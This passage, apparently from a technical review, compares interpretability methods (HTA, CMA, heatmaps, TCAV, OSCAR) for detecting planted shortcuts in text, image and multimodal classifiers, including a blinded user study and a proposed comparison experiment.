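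The comparison of HTA with Integrated Gradients and LIME used 1,000 positive reviews, each with either the "bad" actor's name or a random name inserted. A good method should score the actor's name higher than a random name. HTA and LIME separated the two groups about equally well, and both did better than Integrated Gradients. HTA left a wider gap between the groups, which makes it easier to choose a threshold. It also needs only one pass through the network, while LIME used 3,000.

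Switching off the selected heads reduced the average accuracy loss from 30 points to 6. This supports the explanation of how the shortcut works, though the "good" actor still lowered accuracy on negative reviews by about 11 points.

The random names test whether a method can distinguish a shortcut from a harmless name in the same model. They do not measure how often the method would report a shortcut in a clean model. The test also gave each method the name's position, which made the task easier than searching a whole review.

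All three methods score single features. To score a name made of several tokens, the researchers either summed the token scores or took their maximum, and neither shows whether the model needs the first name and surname together. Eshuijs and colleagues saw a sign of such a joint effect in the rating "4/10", where HTA gave "10" a higher score than "4". GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so the meaning of the rating is available only at "10". HTA therefore attributes to "10" an effect that depends on both numbers.

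### Separate scores for image, text and interaction

Hasić, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Which Modality Decides?*, published a test in August 2026 that does include an interaction score. They study classifiers that take a picture and a text, and they treat each as a single feature. Their method, Counterfactual Modality Attribution (CMA), has three steps:

1. Generate an edited picture and text that change the classifier's prediction. This pair is the baseline.
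2. Compute the classifier's output for the four combinations of original and edited picture and text. This gives a main effect for the picture, one for the text, and their interaction.
3. Compare these three scores with those of a reference group of inputs, and flag the input if its scores are unusual.

The output is the log-odds of the predicted class, and the interaction is the four-term difference.

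The researchers planted rare shortcuts in two datasets. In the handwritten digits with accompanying text, a small mark in the corner indicated the digit 0 in 2% of inputs, and a line naming a site indicated the label in another 2%. In the chest X-rays with reports, a hospital marker on the image indicated "abnormal" in 6% of cases. The researchers kept only test inputs on which the classifier followed the shortcut against the other evidence. The last three columns of the table give each score's share of the total magnitude.

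| Data and shortcut | Flagged | Image | Text | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, none | 0% | 39.6% | 41.2% | 19.2% |
| Digits, image mark | 100% | 74.9% | 15.2% | 10.0% |
| Digits, site line | 73.8% | 8.0% | 72.9% | 19.1% |
| X-rays, none | 0% | 18.8% | 71.7% | 9.4% |
| X-rays, image marker | 100% | 77.7% | 15.7% | 6.6% |

These rates come from very small groups. Before filtering, each row of digits had 15 candidates and each row of X-rays had 10. The 73.8% matches 31 flags on 14 inputs explained three times each. With no false alarms among 15 inputs, the true false-alarm rate could still be almost 20%.

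The method also depends on the shortcut being rare, because it flags unusual inputs. A cue present in half of all pictures would look normal. The researchers included four examples of each shortcut in the reference group but measured the distance to the 25th nearest neighbour, so that these examples could not make each other look typical.

### Did the interaction score help?

The interaction's share of the total did not rise in any of the shortcut cases. With the image mark it fell from 19.2% to 10.0%, and with the site line it stayed the same. This makes sense because each planted cue could determine the label by itself, and so acts as a main effect. The fall might still be useful as a sign of a missing interaction, since the classifier normally combined picture and text on these digits, but the image and text scores changed much more.

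In a suggestive comparison with other methods, Hasić and colleagues measured how well each method separated shortcut cases from normal ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. All the methods used the same reference inputs.

| Method | Separate interaction score | Digits | X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMA | yes | 0.987 | 1.000 |
| InterSHAP | yes | 0.985 | 1.000 |
| EAGLE | no | 0.808 | 0.995 |
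| KernelSHAP | no | 0.774 | 0.655 |
| Input × gradient | no | 0.713 | 0.460 |
| MultiViz | no | 0.681 | 0.675 |
| MM-SHAP | no | 0.438 | 0.360 |

The two methods with a separate interaction score did best, but they also measure the effect of a whole picture or text, while others, such as KernelSHAP and MM-SHAP, add up the scores of many small parts. That difference alone might explain the result, and EAGLE was almost perfect on X-rays without an interaction score. The study did not repeat the detection with only the two main effects, so it does not show that the interaction score helped.

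CMA also located the image shortcuts well, but it did so through its edits. For instance, removing the corner mark from a 7 that the classifier had labeled 0 restored the correct answer.

### When the user does not know what to look for

In the tests described so far, the experimenters knew the shortcut and could choose inputs that contained it. Adebayo and colleagues tested what happens when the user does not know the shortcut. They trained networks to estimate age from hand X-rays, grade arthritis from knee X-rays, and recognise dog breeds. As shortcuts, they planted a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background, each tied to one class.

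They compared four kinds of heatmap: plain gradients, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation, which changes how gradients pass back through ReLU units. They measured the visual similarity of two images, where a score above 0.75 is high and one from 0.2 to 0.4 is weak. The table shows the results for the tag.

| Comparison | Hands | Knees | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut model's heatmap of a tagged picture, and a mask of the tag | 0.65–0.81 | 0.47–0.76 | 0.71–0.88 |
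| Clean model's heatmap of a tagged picture, and a mask of the tag | 0.46–0.61 | 0.41–0.63 | 0.73–0.81 |
| Both models' heatmaps of an untagged picture | 0.35–0.75 | 0.32–0.66 | 0.39–0.64 |

The first row shows that heatmaps could confirm a visible shortcut if the user already had a tagged picture. The second row measures false alarms. The clean models' heatmaps also resembled the tag, even though adding a tag rarely changed their answers. For plain gradients on dogs, the similarity was higher for the clean model (0.76) than for the one that used the tag (0.71). The similarity measure may explain part of this, since a mask of a small tag and many heatmaps are both mostly black.

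The third row represents a user who has only untagged pictures. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that this user would not have discovered the problem from the heatmaps. The numbers are less clear, because a similarity of 0.35 is weak by the paper's own scale, so the two models' heatmaps often differed. But a user would normally have no clean model for comparison, and a difference on untagged pictures would not show that a tag was the cause. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background, even when the researchers looked for it.

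### The blinded user study

The researchers also asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog breed classifier, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). About half had trained a machine learning model. Only some were told about possible shortcuts. Participants saw SmoothGrad heatmaps, TCAV results, influence function results, or only the predictions. TCAV measures how much a prediction depends on a user-defined concept, and influence functions rank training pictures by their effect on a prediction. The table gives the median answers.

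| Explanation | Clean model, not told | Clean model, told | Shortcut model, not told | Shortcut model, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Participants who had not been told about shortcuts did not reject the faulty model with any of the explanations. Only those who had been told and who used TCAV gave it a median rating below the midpoint. The explanations still had some effect. With SmoothGrad or TCAV, ratings fell from 4 to 3 when the model was faulty, while participants who saw only predictions stayed at 4. But a rating of 3 expresses doubt and would not necessarily have stopped anyone from using the classifier.

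### Does the finding carry over to interaction methods?

Adebayo and colleagues did not test an interaction method, so their experiment cannot answer this directly. Several of the difficulties would remain, however.

A method that compares a picture with a baseline cannot measure the effect of a tag that the picture does not contain. It measures the ordinary pixels in the corner where the tag would be, whether it scores them singly or in pairs. The planted signals also moved at least 85% of pictures to the signals' class, whatever else the pictures showed. A cue that strong acts mostly by itself, so a list of the largest interactions might not include it. Like the colour tint discussed earlier, the blurred background might leave every pair with a score of zero. Users would still have to recognise that a tag is a problem, and they would have a longer list of scores to search.

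Interaction scores could do better on a shortcut that works only when combined with another feature, such as a tag that matters only when a horse's outline is present, but none of the planted signals was designed that way.

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) proves that if a single-feature method is complete and linear, a user cannot in general tell from its scores whether the model responds to changes in a feature. The proof allows changes to values other than the baseline, such as making a tag grey when the baseline is black.

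For example, suppose one classifier computes $x$ and another computes $\min(1, 2x)$, with an input of 1 and a baseline of 0. Both outputs rise by 1 from the baseline to the input, so a complete method gives the feature a score of 1 in each. But if $x$ falls to 0.9, the first output drops by 0.1 and the second doesn't change. A complete interaction method also gives a score of 1 in each, because there is no second feature to interact with. Adding pair scores therefore doesn't distinguish the two classifiers, but measuring how each output responds to the change in $x$ does.

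### Statistics over many heatmaps

Users in the blinded study judged heatmaps by eye. OSCAR, a December 2025 method by Achara and colleagues, uses statistics instead. It compares three models: the one under audit, one trained for the same task on balanced data, and one trained to predict the suspected attribute, such as a patient's sex.

OSCAR works as follows:

1. Make a heatmap of every test picture with each model.
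2. Divide the pictures into regions and rank the regions of each heatmap by their average score.
3. Take each region's median rank over all pictures, which gives one ranking per model.
4. Measure how closely the audited model's ranking matches the attribute model's, after removing what the balanced model's ranking can explain.

The last number is a partial correlation. A high value means that the audited model relies on regions useful for predicting the attribute more than the task itself requires. OSCAR then maps the regions that contribute most to the correlation.

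Achara and colleagues tested it on hair colour in photographs of faces, fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays, and Alzheimer's disease in brain scans. In each, they made the label depend strongly on sex in the training data. The partial correlations ranged from 0.76 to 0.97. Adding more counterexamples to the training data lowered the correlation towards zero for X-rays and below zero for faces, which provides the graded control that a sound test needs.

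They also compared OSCAR with a common alternative, which checks whether a simple classifier can predict the attribute from the network's internal representation. The biased and balanced models scored almost the same, at 0.982 and 0.972 for faces, where 1 is perfect. The balanced model did much better on its worst group even though it also contained the information, so finding an attribute in a network is weak evidence that the network relies on it.

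OSCAR addresses only part of the problem that Adebayo and colleagues raised. The auditor doesn't need to know where the cue is, but must already suspect an attribute, have labels for it and be able to train a balanced model. OSCAR's significance test may also make a correlation look more certain than it is, because it shuffles the regions as if they were independent. Neighbouring regions in fact have similar scores, since each heatmap is a coarse map from near the end of the network, enlarged to the size of the picture.

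### The missing comparison

OSCAR, like HTA, ranks single features. No study seems to have run both interaction methods and single-feature methods on the same planted joint shortcut, with a clean model to count false alarms, although one may have been overlooked. The test by Hasić and colleagues comes closest, but its shortcuts did not require an interaction between features. The *H-Sets* test on digits with a planted patch had no clean model. Ordinary heatmaps found the same logos and annotations that BiLRP did.

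Such a study could use the modified datasets and models that Bastings and colleagues released, which include the token-in-context and ordered-pair shortcuts. The short film reviews average 20 words, so each has only about 190 word pairs. Integrated Hessians would work on BERT without replacing its activations, because they are already smooth. The models trained on the original data could serve as clean controls.

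Gradient size already finds the two words almost perfectly for BERT, so finding them would not be enough to show that an interaction method has an advantage. The study would also need models in which the same two words act separately, or in which either one is enough. An interaction method would show an advantage if it could tell these models apart, with several baselines, when the single-feature rankings looked the same.
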